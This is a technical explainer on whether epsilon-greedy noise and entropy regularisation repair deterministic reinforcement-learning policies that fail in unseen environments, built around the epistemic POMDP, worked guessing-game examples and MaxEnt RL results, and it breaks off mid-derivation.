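# Do epsilon-greedy noise and entropy regularisation repair deterministic policies that fail in unknown environments?

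## What are the two fixes, and what fault should they repair?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. It usually trains in a limited set of environments, such as a few hundred levels of a video game, and often performs badly in levels it has never seen. In a typical failure, the agent makes a wrong move, ends up back where it was, and repeats the move until time runs out. Adding some randomness to its choices looks like an easy fix, and the two standard ways to do this are epsilon-greedy noise and entropy regularisation. Whether either one works depends on what causes the failure.

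*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) explains the source of the failure with the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. The robot can peek through the window of every habitat, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can use a hand-drawn map that unambiguously identifies the otter enclosure. Because the robot trains on a limited number of zoos, it can learn to read all of their maps perfectly. The map then succeeds 100% of the time in training, so an algorithm that maximises reward will settle on it. In new zoos the robot will misread some maps. If it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, peeking would have worked better, even though it was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

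The optimiser has already found the best policy for the training zoos, so more practice in them would change nothing. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar conflict in video games. They compare the trained agent to a speed-runner, a player who has memorised a level's hazards and the exact inputs that beat it. If only one training level has two enemies before the first platform, an agent that sees two enemies can identify the level and replay its best route. They prove that a policy that carries over to new levels because it ignores such clues may score worse on the training levels than one that exploits them.

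### Why a known environment needs no randomness

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a rule T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that state s′ comes next, a distribution ρ over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent sees the state in full. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if one action always has probability 1, and stochastic otherwise. The agent's aim is the highest expected return,

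J(π; M) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where M stands for the MDP and the expectation covers chance in both the policy and the environment. The discount factor makes late rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a reward of 1 with γ = 0.99 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

A classical theorem states that every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. A memoryless policy chooses actions from the current observation alone, with no record of what it tried earlier in the episode. Suppose Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A policy that mixes several actions in s earns a weighted average of their Q values, which cannot exceed the largest of them, so the agent loses nothing by always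 taking the action with the largest Q. Memory doesn't help either, because the current state already contains everything that affects what happens next.

Both halves of that argument require the agent to see the full state. In a partially observed MDP, or POMDP, the agent sees only part of the state. Murphy's example is an agent in a maze whose current view shows a door. Many places in the maze may look like that, and each may call for a different action. An adaptive policy, which uses what has happened so far in the episode, can narrow down where the agent is. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a policy based on the latest observation as the naïve approach to a POMDP and one based on the whole history as the improved approach.

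Randomness can partly make up for an agent's lack of memory. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, imagine a cookie in one of two jars. A policy that always opens the left jar never finds the cookie if it is in the right one. If the two jars are equally likely, a memoryless agent that flips a fair coin each time needs two looks on average, while an adaptive agent that switches jars after a failure needs one and a half. The averaging argument fails here because the memoryless agent must use the same probabilities on every look, so the number of looks it needs is not a weighted average of what the two fixed choices would need, one of which never finds the cookie.

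### What a limited training set hides

Finding the otters in a zoo is a fully observable task in the ordinary sense if the agent can see a clear map that shows where they are. Ghosh and colleagues argue that limited training still makes the task partially observable, or a POMDP.

*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), a popular account of the work, uses the example of a maze that the agent sees whole, from above. An agent that has learned a deterministic policy will sometimes try to step into a wall. It stays where it is, and because the picture has not changed, it picks the same step again. The agent can see every wall, but it lacks the correct rule for predicting the consequences of a move from the picture. A finite set of training mazes cannot determine that rule, because many candidate rules fit all the training mazes but disagree about a new one.

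Bayesian statistics expresses this with a prior, which gives each possible MDP a probability before training. After the agent has seen training data D, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior p(M | D), the probability the agent should now give each possible MDP. Each M is a complete account of how every level works, seen and unseen. For the zookeeper, each M corresponds to one way of reading maps that gets all the training maps right.

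A test episode is then like a draw from the posterior whose result nobody tells the agent. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and not from chance in the environment). Formally:

- The state is a pair (M, s): the identity of the environment, and the current state within it.
- The observation is s alone.
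- An episode starts in (M, s₀) with probability p(M | D) · ρ(s₀), where ρ is M's own starting distribution.
- M stays fixed until the episode ends, while s and the rewards follow M's rules.

Their Proposition 5.1 connects this construction to the thing everyone wants to know, the agent's performance at test time. If nature draws the true MDP from the prior, then the expected test return of any policy π, given the training data, equals its return in the epistemic POMDP:

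J(π; epistemic POMDP) = E[ J(π; M) ], with M drawn from p(M | D).

The proof only applies the definitions, since both sides average the same returns over the same posterior. The Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest return in the epistemic POMDP, therefore also has the highest expected test return.

In the zoo example, suppose for illustration that the posterior gives probability 0.8 to the enclosure that the robot reads off a new map. Following the map then has an expected success rate of 80%, while peeking has a success rate of 95% under every M. In the training zoos, all the surviving candidates agree, so following the map succeeds 100% of the time and the robot sees no sign of the problem during training.

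The proposition's "if" condition is hard to meet. Nobody knows the right prior over mazes or zoo maps, and Ghosh and colleagues concede that maintaining a posterior over environments is difficult when the observations are images. The equality also concerns an average over all the worlds that fit the data, so it does not guarantee anything about the one world the agent is in. The proposition is best read as identifying the right objective without providing a method for achieving it.

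In the epistemic POMDP of Ghosh and colleagues, the level's description can be fully visible, as the map is. The hidden part is what the description implies, which more training levels would reveal but a better camera would not. This is easy to confuse with a more familiar problem, in which some parameter of the dynamics changes and the agent's observations do not reveal it. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) covers that problem, and Murphy describes the epistemic POMDP in much the same terms, as an MDP with a hidden parameter that differs from level to level.

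This kind of ignorance does not matter if one policy is optimal in every environment that the posterior allows. Otherwise, the classical theorem no longer guarantees that a deterministic policy is optimal. Rahme (2022) points out in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* that an agent that keeps giving the same wrong answer does worse than one that guesses at random, because the random guesser is eventually right. The best adaptive policy for a POMDP can still be deterministic, since it can try the most likely option, rule it out and move to the next, but the best memoryless policy is in general stochastic. The two fixes are worth considering because most standard algorithms train memoryless policies.

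### The two fixes

Epsilon-greedy noise is the simpler of the two. With probability ε, a uniformly random action replaces the one the agent has chosen. If there are k actions and the agent would otherwise take the one with the highest learned value (the greedy action), the probabilities become

- 1 − ε + ε/k for the greedy action,
- ε/k for each of the others.

Entropy regularisation changes what the agent optimises. The entropy of a policy in state s,

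H(π(· | s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), summed over the actions a,

measures how spread out its choice is. It is zero when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, log k, when all k actions are equally likely. The method adds this quantity to the reward at every step, scaled by a temperature τ:

J_τ(π; M) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + τ H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ], summed over the steps t.

Maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) reinforcement learning makes this sum the objective. Eysenbach and Levine fix τ at 1, while *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) keeps an explicit coefficient and gives the usual reasons for adding the bonus, to encourage exploration and make the problem smoother.

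For a single decision the solution has a simple form. The agent maximises Σ π(a) Q(a) + τ H(π). The first term favours putting all the probability on the best action and the second favours equal shares. At the optimum, Q(a) − τ log π(a) must be the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. Solving for π gives

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ), summed over all actions b.

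The same formula holds over many steps if Q also includes future entropy bonuses. The policy is close to greedy when τ is low and close to uniform when τ is high. Murphy lists the same formula as Boltzmann exploration, which applies it directly to estimated rewards.

Take a state with three actions, left, right and wait, and let only the learned value of "right" vary:

| | Left | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
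| **Learned values, top two close** | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.15 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 0.2 | 62.0% | 37.6% | 0.4% |
| **Learned values, top one clear** | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.15 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 0.2 | 98.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

Epsilon-greedy exploration uses only which action has the highest learned value, so it adds the same amount of randomness in every state. The entropy bonus makes the policy more random where the learned values are close and less random where one action's value is much higher than the others.

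Suppose the agent then enters a new level where "left" runs into a wall and only one of the other two actions leads out. The greedy policy never leaves. Epsilon-greedy noise gets the agent out after 20 tries on average, whichever action leads out. With the entropy bonus and close values, the average is under 3 tries if the way out is "right" and about 240 if it is "wait". With "left" clearly ahead, the averages are about 92 tries for "right" and 151 for "wait". The entropy bonus is therefore much faster than epsilon-greedy noise when training has left the correct action a close second, but much slower in the other cases.

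Close values in training don't measure how uncertain the agent is about a new level. Suppose the zookeeper's choice is a single decision at the gate, with learned values of 1 for the map and 0.95 for peeking. At τ = 0.05, the formula makes the robot peek 27% of the time. It would peek just as often whether it could read 99% of new maps or 50%, because the training values are the same in both cases. If it can read 80% of them, it succeeds about 84% of the time, compared with about 81% under epsilon-greedy noise at ε = 0.15. Both beat the 80% from always using the map, but always peeking would achieve 95%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in other environments, ignoring the agent's own uncertainty in this way can lose nearly all the achievable reward.

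### Randomness in training and randomness at test time

Both methods became popular for a different purpose, gathering varied experience during training. An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never find out that another one is better. Epsilon-greedy noise guarantees that it keeps trying every action, and Murphy notes that one can shrink ε to zero as learning proceeds. A wasted move in training does little harm, because the agent learns something from it. At test time the learning is over, and in the setting of Ghosh and colleagues the score comes from a single episode. A random move is then useful only if it improves that episode's score by getting the agent out of a mistake it would otherwise repeat.

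Doing the first job well does not accomplish the second. In a game of guessing an image's label, Ghosh and colleagues gave the learner the outcome of every possible guess on every training image, so exploration could not have been the obstacle. The policy it learned still repeated its wrong guesses on new images.

Researchers often keep the randomness for training and drop it afterwards. Eysenbach and Levine observe that many MaxEnt papers train a stochastic policy and then evaluate its deterministic version. They find this troubling for the usual explanation based on exploration, because it suggests that the stochastic policy was never what anyone wanted to optimise. Both versions use the same trained network. Greedy evaluation takes the policy's most probable action at each step, while sampled evaluation draws an action from its probabilities. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization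 Gap Measure?*, trained agents on procedurally generated games with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and tested each agent both ways. He also audited earlier codebases for the same games and found one method that keeps epsilon-greedy noise during testing, at ε = 0.05.

Noise in training can help an agent on new levels by changing what it learns, for example because it has wandered off the best route and seen more of each level. Noise at test time only changes how the agent acts on the values it has already learned. If an experiment trains one agent with an entropy bonus and another without, then samples actions from both, the first agent will usually also act more randomly in the test. A difference in their results could then come from what the agents learned, from how randomly they acted in the test, or from both.

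## When does acting at random help in an unknown environment?

How much a random move helps at test time depends on what happens after a mistake. Ghosh and colleagues study this in a guessing game where the agent sees one image per episode and names a label at each step. The right label ends the episode without penalty. A wrong label brings a penalty of 1, and the agent must guess again on the same image. Only these repeated guesses make the game a reinforcement learning problem rather than ordinary image classification. With a single guess per image, the best policy would be to name the most likely label.

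The game used FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent trained on 10,000 of the pictures, and an episode stopped after 20 guesses. The learning algorithm was DQN (deep Q-network), which trains a neural network to predict the return from each action and then takes the action with the highest prediction. On a new picture, a DQN agent names either the right label at once or the same wrong label 20 times.

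Ghosh and colleagues compared this agent with two others that change their answers. One copies the DQN agent's first guess and, if that guess is wrong, picks uniformly at random among all ten labels from then on. The other tries labels in the order ranked by a classifier trained on the same 10,000 pictures, without repeating any. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the DQN agent did worst on new ones.

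Suppose the first guess is right on 90% of new pictures. The DQN agent makes 20 wrong guesses on each of the others, for an average of 2 per picture. Guessing at random after a first miss lowers the average to about 0.88. Elimination lowers it to between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on how informative the ranking still is once its top label has failed. Guessing at random from the first step would average about 7.9 wrong guesses per picture, so it would beat the DQN agent only if that agent's first guess were right on fewer than about 60% of new pictures.

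The comparison with the agent that guesses randomly after a miss is the better controlled of the two, because both agents in it make the same first guess and differ only in what they do next. The elimination agent uses a separate network, whose first guesses may be slightly better or worse.

Neither alternative uses epsilon-greedy noise or entropy regularisation, though. An agent can switch to random guessing after a miss only if it has information about the miss, and a memoryless agent whose only input is the picture has none. The experiment shows that repeating a wrong answer substantially hurts performance and that even crude ways of avoiding it help. It doesn't show how much a memoryless agent can gain from randomness, but the game is simple enough for us to calculate this.

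### The best policy without memory

In the epistemic POMDP, each possible environment is one way of labelling all the pictures. Let p(y) be the posterior probability that y is the right label for the agent's current picture, which is the total posterior probability of the environments that give the picture that label. Assume for now no time limit and no discounting.

An agent with memory should use elimination, trying each label at most once, because repeating a failed label wastes a guess. It should try the labels in order from most to least likely. If a less likely label comes directly before a more likely one, swapping the two lowers the expected number of wrong guesses.

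An agent without memory names y with the same probability π(y) at every step. If y is the right label, the agent needs 1/π(y) guesses on average, and all but the last of them are wrong. Averaging over the possible labels gives

expected wrong guesses = Σ p(y)/π(y) − 1, summed over the labels y.

The agent's problem is to minimise Σ p/π while keeping the probabilities π(y) at a total of 1. At the minimum, moving a sliver of probability from one label to another must leave the sum unchanged. The sum falls at a rate of p(y)/π(y)² as π(y) grows, so this quantity must be the same for every label. It follows that

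π(y) = √p(y) / Σ √p(z), summed over all labels z,

and the expected number of wrong guesses under this rule is (Σ √p(z))² − 1. Ghosh and colleagues derive the same square-root rule, which MaxEnt RL reproduces for one particular choice of reward.

An agent that matches its uncertainty exactly, by sampling each label in proportion to p rather than its square root, does no better in this game than one that ignores the picture and guesses uniformly. This holds even if its posterior is perfectly calibrated. When a label with probability 0.01 is the right one, the agent makes 99 wrong guesses on average before naming it. This happens one time in a hundred, so the label adds 0.99 to the expected number of wrong guesses. In general each label adds 1 − p(y), so the total for n labels is n − 1, the same as for uniform guessing.

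The square-root rule avoids this by naming unlikely labels at rates higher than their probabilities. Its loss is at most n − 1, a value it reaches only when all the labels are equally likely.

The table gives the expected number of wrong guesses on two pictures with three possible labels each. The agent is fairly unsure about the first picture and almost certain about the second.

| Policy | p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) |
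|---|---|---|
| Elimination (needs memory) | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Likeliest label first, uniform after a miss (needs memory) | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Square-root rule | 1.56 | 0.42 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.72 | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.25 | 3.44 | 0.42 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 8.75 | 0.65 |
| Sampling in proportion to p | 2 | 2 |
| Uniform guessing | 2 | 2 |
| Same label every time | unbounded | unbounded |

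Randomness repairs deterministic policies by reducing the expected number of wrong guesses from unbounded to small, but memory helps much more. On the first picture, the best memoryless policy makes almost four times as many wrong guesses as elimination. A policy that remembers only that its first guess failed already beats every memoryless policy.

### How much noise is the right amount?

On the first picture, epsilon-greedy noise at ε = 0.1 does far worse than ignoring the picture and guessing uniformly. The most likely label is wrong 30% of the time, and the agent then names each of the other two only once in 30 guesses. It therefore makes 29 wrong guesses on average before the right one, which adds 8.7 (30% of 29) to the overall average. Halving ε to 0.05 roughly doubles this figure, to 17.7. Epsilon-greedy noise does better than uniform guessing on this picture only if ε is above 0.45.

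The best value is ε = 0.72, at which the agent names the most likely label 52% of the time, as it does under the square-root rule. The small difference between the two, 1.60 for epsilon-greedy and 1.56 for the square-root rule, arises because epsilon-greedy noise chooses the other two labels equally often, although one is twice as likely as the other.

On the second picture the best value is ε = 0.25, where epsilon-greedy noise matches the square-root rule exactly because the two unlikely labels are equally likely. Using 0.72 on this picture raises the cost from 0.42 to 0.97, and using 0.25 on the first picture raises it from 1.60 to 3.44. Rahme concludes that the randomness in a policy should reflect how uncertain the agent is about each decision, and that adding the same amount everywhere is suboptimal.

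Using a single compromise value of ε for both pictures does moderate harm in this example. If both pictures are equally common, the best single value is about ε = 0.57, which gives 1.20 wrong guesses on average, compared with 0.99 for the square-root rule. Many practitioners would accept that difference for a simpler method.

Finding the compromise value of ε is harder. The agent knows the label of every training picture for certain, so anyone who tunes ε for the highest training score will set it to 0. Choosing ε sensibly requires pictures that the agent has not trained on, and the right value depends on how uncertain the agent is about them.

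The results also depend partly on the assumption of unlimited guesses. With a limit of 20, naming the same label every time has an expected loss of 6 on the first picture, and ε = 0.1 has an expected loss of about 4.3. The results for uniform guessing and the square-root rule barely change, because these policies almost always finish within 20 guesses.

Discounting matters more. If γ = 0, only the first guess counts, and the best policy is to name the likeliest label. Ghosh and colleagues solve the game explicitly for γ = 0 and γ = 1. For values in between, the same argument about moving a sliver of probability shows that 1 − γ + γπ(y) must be proportional to √p(y) for every label that the agent names at all. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two likeliest labels, a deterministic policy is the best memoryless one as long as

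√(p₂/p₁) ≤ 1 − γ.

Some randomness helps once γ exceeds about 0.47 on the first picture and about 0.90 on the second. The more certain the agent is of its first answer, the higher γ must be before randomness helps. At γ = 0.99, the best memoryless policy is stochastic on both pictures.

### When randomness can raise the expected return

Randomness helps in the guessing game because the agent has no memory and sees the same picture again after a miss. If the agent had memory, or did not see the same picture again, some deterministic policy would be at least as good as every stochastic one.

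Take first a memoryless agent that never meets the same observation twice in an episode. Pick one observation o and hold the policy fixed everywhere else. The agent comes to o at most once, so its expected return is

constant + Σ π(a | o) V(a), summed over the actions a,

where V(a) is the average contribution from taking action a at o, across all the environments that the posterior allows. This expression is linear in the action probabilities. The agent loses nothing by moving all the probability at o to the action with the largest V(a). It can then do the same at the next observation, and so on until the whole policy is deterministic. The robot zookeeper's single decision at the gate is a case of this kind, which is why always peeking through the windows did better than any mixture of peeking and reading the map.

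The argument fails if the agent can return to o, as in the search for a cookie in two jars. In the guessing game, the chance of missing label y three times in a row is (1 − π(y))³. This is not linear in π(y), so a mixture can beat every pure choice.

The argument holds again if the agent has memory. An agent that remembers everything can treat its whole history as its observation, and no history occurs twice in an episode. A step counter alone is enough. A policy that names the most likely label at step one, the second most likely at step two, and so on works by elimination without recording its guesses.

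Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan's *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994) shows how much acting at random can matter. It examines the common practice of applying ordinary reinforcement learning to partially observed tasks by treating sensor readings as full states. Its example amounts to two rooms that look identical to the agent. The action "left" always leads to the left room and "right" to the right room. The agent earns R whenever it changes rooms and loses R whenever it stays.

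A deterministic memoryless policy has to choose the same action forever, so it changes rooms at most once and then loses R at every step. Flipping a fair coin earns an average of 0 per step. Alternating between the two actions earns R at every step, except perhaps the first. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the best possible returns are:

- −8 for a deterministic memoryless policy that happens to start in the better room for it,
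- 0 for a stochastic memoryless policy,
- 8 for the alternating policy, even if it starts in the worse room for it,
- 10 for an agent that can see which room it is in.

All of these gaps grow in proportion to R, so a stochastic policy can outperform the best deterministic one by any amount, and an alternating policy can outperform both by any amount. Singh and colleagues nevertheless set alternating policies aside because the agent has to remember how much time has passed to follow one. They proposed searching among stochastic memoryless policies instead, as a less demanding alternative to estimating the hidden state.

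Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, modelled learning agents in a version of this task. The agent had a sensor that reported which room it was in, with an adjustable error rate. When the sensor was pure noise, an agent that explored a lot learned to choose left or right with equal probability, for an average reward of 0. An agent that almost always took its highest-valued action swung between "nearly always left" and "nearly always right", for an average of about −1. When this second agent could also remember its last action, it learned to alternate within two updates and received 1 per step, the maximum. The swings are partly due to a simplification in the model, which gives the agent unlimited experience between updates, but the three outcomes rank in the same order as in the original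 example.

In one case, where the sensor was right 51% of the time, the agent that explored less did slightly better, with an average reward of 0.02 compared with 0.013. It had settled on a deterministic policy of leaving whichever room the sensor reported. The sensor's errors made its movements random, so it changed rooms 51% of the time. Similarly, an agent stuck against a wall in a video game may get loose without added noise, even with a deterministic policy, if moving enemies or scenery change the image it receives from one step to the next.

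Barfuss and Mann also tested a small maze of 11 squares with one rewarding exit and one penalised one. One agent could sense only whether there was a wall directly to its east or west, while another saw its exact position. The agent that saw its position did best with little randomness and a strong concern for future reward, but the agent with the limited sensor did better with more randomness and less concern for the future. Even at its best, the limited agent earned only about a tenth as much as the other. Letting it remember either its last action or its previous observation closed about half of the gap.

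Operations researchers have reached the same conclusion while looking for a single policy that does well across several plausible models of one system, such as a disease or a machine that wears out. *Policy-based branch-and-bound for infinite-horizon Multi-model Markov decision processes* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021) defines a multi-model MDP as a finite set of MDPs with the same states and actions, each with a weight. The goal is to find the policy with the highest weighted average return. If the weights are posterior probabilities, this problem is the epistemic POMDP for a finite number of candidate environments.

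Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch (2018), in *Computation of weighted sums of rewards for concurrent MDPs*, study processes that go on indefinitely under a policy that must apply the same rule at every step. They show that the best such policy can be stochastic and strictly better than every deterministic one. They also note that some deterministic policy is always optimal when the number of steps is fixed and the policy may depend on the step number. Both results fit the condition above, since a policy that takes the step number into account never meets the same situation twice.

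On the test problems of Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch, the best deterministic policy was usually as good as the best policy that their more general methods could find. Those methods may have missed better stochastic policies, because some had trouble converging and others guarantee only a local optimum (a policy that no small change improves). Even so, the result is a reason not to generalise too quickly from the guessing game, which penalises a wrong deterministic choice as heavily as possible.

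Ahluwalia and colleagues search only for deterministic policies, because these are easier to carry out and interpret. One of their test cases is deciding when to start treating a patient with HIV, and a clinical guideline is unlikely to tell the doctor to choose at random. Even with this restriction, the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that solves every large instance in a reasonable time.

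The condition applies to the expected return. Randomising can still improve the worst case, even in a single decision. If there is time to open only one of the two cookie jars, a coin toss has a 50% chance of finding the cookie wherever it is, while a fixed choice has no chance if the cookie is in the other jar. If the cookie is equally likely to be in either jar, both methods have a 50% chance overall.

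### When random actions beat the trained policy but caution beats both

Acting at random may help an agent without memory that keeps getting the same observation, but it does not always. Ghosh and colleagues give two examples in which such an agent has learned a bad deterministic policy and the best replacement is a different deterministic policy.

The first, their Proposition B.1, shows that a policy can be optimal in nearly every environment that the posterior allows and still do worse on average than choosing actions uniformly at random. The agent has two actions. "Stay" always earns 0. "Switch" earns 1 per step with probability 1 − δ, where δ is small, but in the remaining cases the agent is in an environment where "switch" costs c per step. An agent that always switches earns an average per step of

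(1 − δ) − δc = 1 − δ(1 + c).

Always switching loses on average if c is greater than 1/δ − 1. With δ = 0.01 and c = 199, for instance, always switching is optimal in 99% of the environments but loses 1 per step on average. An agent that picks one of the two actions at random switches half as often and so loses 0.5 per step.

An agent that switches with probability q loses q per step, so the best memoryless policy is always to stay (q = 0). That policy is deterministic, so the trained policy didn't need more randomness. Epsilon-greedy noise around "switch" can't produce a policy that always stays. At ε = 0.1 the agent still switches 95% of the time and loses 0.95 per step. Even at ε = 1, when every action is random, it loses 0.5.

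The agent's problem is that it takes a gamble with a bad expected value, and noise helps only because it makes the agent gamble less often. An engineer who tried several values of ε would see the score improve with every increase and might wrongly conclude that the agent had been stuck, as it is in the guessing game. A test in which random actions beat the trained policy therefore does not show that randomness is the right fix.

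Memory could help here too if the agent could see its rewards, because it could find out which of the two environments it was in by trying "switch" once. With γ = 0.99, trying once and continuing only if the result was good has an expected return of about 97, while always staying has a return of 0. The cautious policy of always staying is best only for an agent that cannot learn during the episode.

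In the second example, Proposition B.2, the best memoryless policy takes an action that is wrong in every environment. There are two equally likely environments and three actions. "Stay" earns 0 in both. "Switch 1" earns 1 per step in the first environment and loses 2 in the second, and "switch 2" does the reverse. The matching switch is optimal in each environment, but either switch loses 0.5 per step on average, so an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in should stay.

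Randomising between the two optimal policies doesn't help, because any mixture of them also loses 0.5 per step. Uniform noise over all three actions loses only a third of a point per step, since the agent stays a third of the time, but this is still worse than always staying. An agent could learn the best policy for each environment perfectly and still not find the right action, because none of those policies takes it. Peeking through the windows is such an action for the robot zookeeper.

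## When is entropy regularisation exactly the right answer?

In the guessing game, a memoryless agent does best by naming each label with probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability. An entropy bonus produces exactly this behaviour if the reward has the right form. Eysenbach and Levine proved this while looking for problems that MaxEnt RL solves exactly. The two kinds they found were repeated attempts at a hidden target and a game against an adversary who chooses the reward.

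### Repeated attempts at a hidden target

One of their examples is a physician who cannot observe which illness a patient has. The physician prescribes a medicine, and if it fails, the patient returns a week later and the physician tries again. The aim is to keep the number of visits low.

In the formal version, each attempt is a complete episode of an ordinary MDP. Before the first attempt, nature draws a target trajectory h*, a full sequence of states and actions, from a distribution p(h) that the agent knows. An attempt succeeds if the agent produces exactly h*, and the target stays the same until an attempt succeeds. The problem is a POMDP because the agent never sees the target.

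Let π(h) be the probability that policy π produces trajectory h in one attempt. If the policy is the same on every attempt, the agent needs 1/π(h*) attempts on average. Eysenbach and Levine call the expected number of attempts the regret:

Regret(π) = E[ 1/π(h*) ], with h* drawn from p.

A policy that can never produce one of the possible targets has infinite regret. In the guessing game, regret is the number of wrong guesses plus one, so the same square-root rule minimises it, with π(h) proportional to √p(h).

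At temperature τ = 1, the MaxEnt policy for a single decision is proportional to exp(r), where r is the reward. If r = ½ log p, then exp(r) = √p, so the best policy for many attempts also solves a single-attempt problem with an entropy bonus. At any other temperature, the reward has to be (τ/2) log p.

Their Lemma 4.1 extends this to attempts with many steps. It assumes that some policy produces trajectories in proportion to √p, which is not always possible. For instance, if the environment flips a coin during the attempt, the agent can't change how often heads comes up, even if matching √p would require a different frequency. Under this assumption, MaxEnt RL with some reward r(s, a) has the same solution as the repeated-attempt problem.

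Lemma 4.2 covers goal-reaching, where a target's probability depends only on its last state and action. The reward is then zero until the last step, when it equals half the logarithm of the target's weight. The lemma assumes that some policy can end in each final state and action with a frequency proportional to the square root of that weight. This assumption holds if, for each final state and action, some policy is certain to reach that pair on the last step.

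Suppose a robot is looking for a tool that is in one of three rooms, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and one route leads to each room. The rewards for reaching the rooms should be about −0.18, −0.80 and −1.15. With these rewards and τ = 1, the robot visits the rooms on 52%, 28% and 20% of its trips, which matches the square-root rule.

The number of routes matters because the target in the lemma is still a whole trajectory. If ten routes of equal length lead to the least likely room, they count as ten separate targets, and the entropy bonus spreads the robot's trips over all of them. The robot then goes to that room 71% of the time. If any route to the correct room is good enough, it makes 4.8 fruitless trips on average, compared with 2 if it chose evenly among the rooms.

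### Where the reward would have to come from

Ghosh and colleagues restate the result in their own framework as Proposition B.3. In certain goal-reaching problems, MaxEnt RL optimises an epistemic POMDP in which the posterior over reward functions has a specific form. The guessing game is an example with a single state, the picture. Each candidate label corresponds to an environment whose reward function favours that label. MaxEnt RL finds the best memoryless policy if the agent's reward for naming label y is ½ log p(y).

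That reward already contains the posterior. An agent trained on pictures where only one label is right has no reason to learn that reward. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 1 for its favoured label on a new picture and 0 for each of the other two. Its policy then depends only on τ, and it would be optimal if the posterior were proportional to exp(2r/τ). The table compares this implied posterior with the results on the two pictures from the guessing game.

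| Temperature | How often the agent names its favoured label | Posterior probability that would justify this | Wrong guesses, p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Wrong guesses, p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 99.99% | 99.9999996% | about 6,600 | about 440 |
| τ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 99.99% | 44.8 | 3.0 |
| τ = 0.5 | 78.7% | 96.5% | 2.71 | 0.43 |
| τ = 1 | 57.6% | 78.7% | 1.63 | 0.80 |
| τ = 1.3 | 51.9% | 70.0% | 1.60 | 0.97 |
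| Reward of ½ log p, τ = 1 | 52.3% or 83.2% | the true posterior | 1.56 | 0.42 |

For the first picture, τ = 1 comes close to the minimum because it implies a posterior of 79% for the favoured label, which happens to be close to the true 70%. At τ = 0.1 the agent behaves as if each of the other labels had a probability of about two in a billion, so it does very badly when one of them is right. No single temperature suits both pictures, just as no single ε did.

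Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge the "obvious criticism" that their proof doesn't show how to obtain the reward. For attempts with many steps, the reward in the proof is the logarithm of the optimal policy's action probabilities, plus a constant, so writing it down requires already knowing that policy.

The same construction supports a much broader claim in the paper's appendix, that MaxEnt RL can find the best memoryless policy for any POMDP. This is true if someone supplies a suitable reward function, which the paper calls a "magical reward function" in a related case, but learning that function requires solving the original problem first.

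One defence of MaxEnt RL is that it minimises regret in some repeated-attempt problem, even if nobody has specified one, and this might explain why it works well in practice. But the same is true of any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, including uniform guessing and epsilon-greedy noise, because π is optimal when the posterior p is proportional to π². The defence therefore gives no reason to prefer the entropy bonus, unless the posterior that the bonus implies resembles the agent's real uncertainty.

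The resemblance is easiest to arrange when a designer knows p and bases the reward on it. Eysenbach and Levine did this in a simulation with five actions, one of which was the hidden target. They drew p at random, set the rewards to ½ log p and let the agent learn them from noisy samples. The agent's regret, averaged over ten such problems, converged to the minimum. This confirms the algebra, but they had built the posterior into the reward themselves. A household robot might come close to this case if its designer knew how often users wanted each chore and the robot could not tell which one a user wanted today.

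Even then, the policy is the best only among policies that do not change between attempts. Eysenbach and Levine call this assumption strong, but realistic where a failure gives no information about the true task. In their own problem, however, a failure is informative. If only one medicine can cure the patient, a physician who remembers last week's prescription will not repeat it, and ruling out failed medicines again does better than the square-root rule.

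### A game against an adversary who picks the reward

In the second kind of problem, an adversary chooses the reward function from a fixed set after the agent has chosen its policy, and the agent wants the highest return it can guarantee. This requires no posterior. The adversary can easily exploit a fixed choice, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The proof rests on a known fact about entropy. For any policy π and any other distribution q over the same actions, the average of −log q(a) under π is at least H(π), and the two are equal when q = π. So for a single decision at τ = 1,

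E[ r(a) ] + H(π) = min over q of E[ r(a) − log q(a) ], with a drawn from π.

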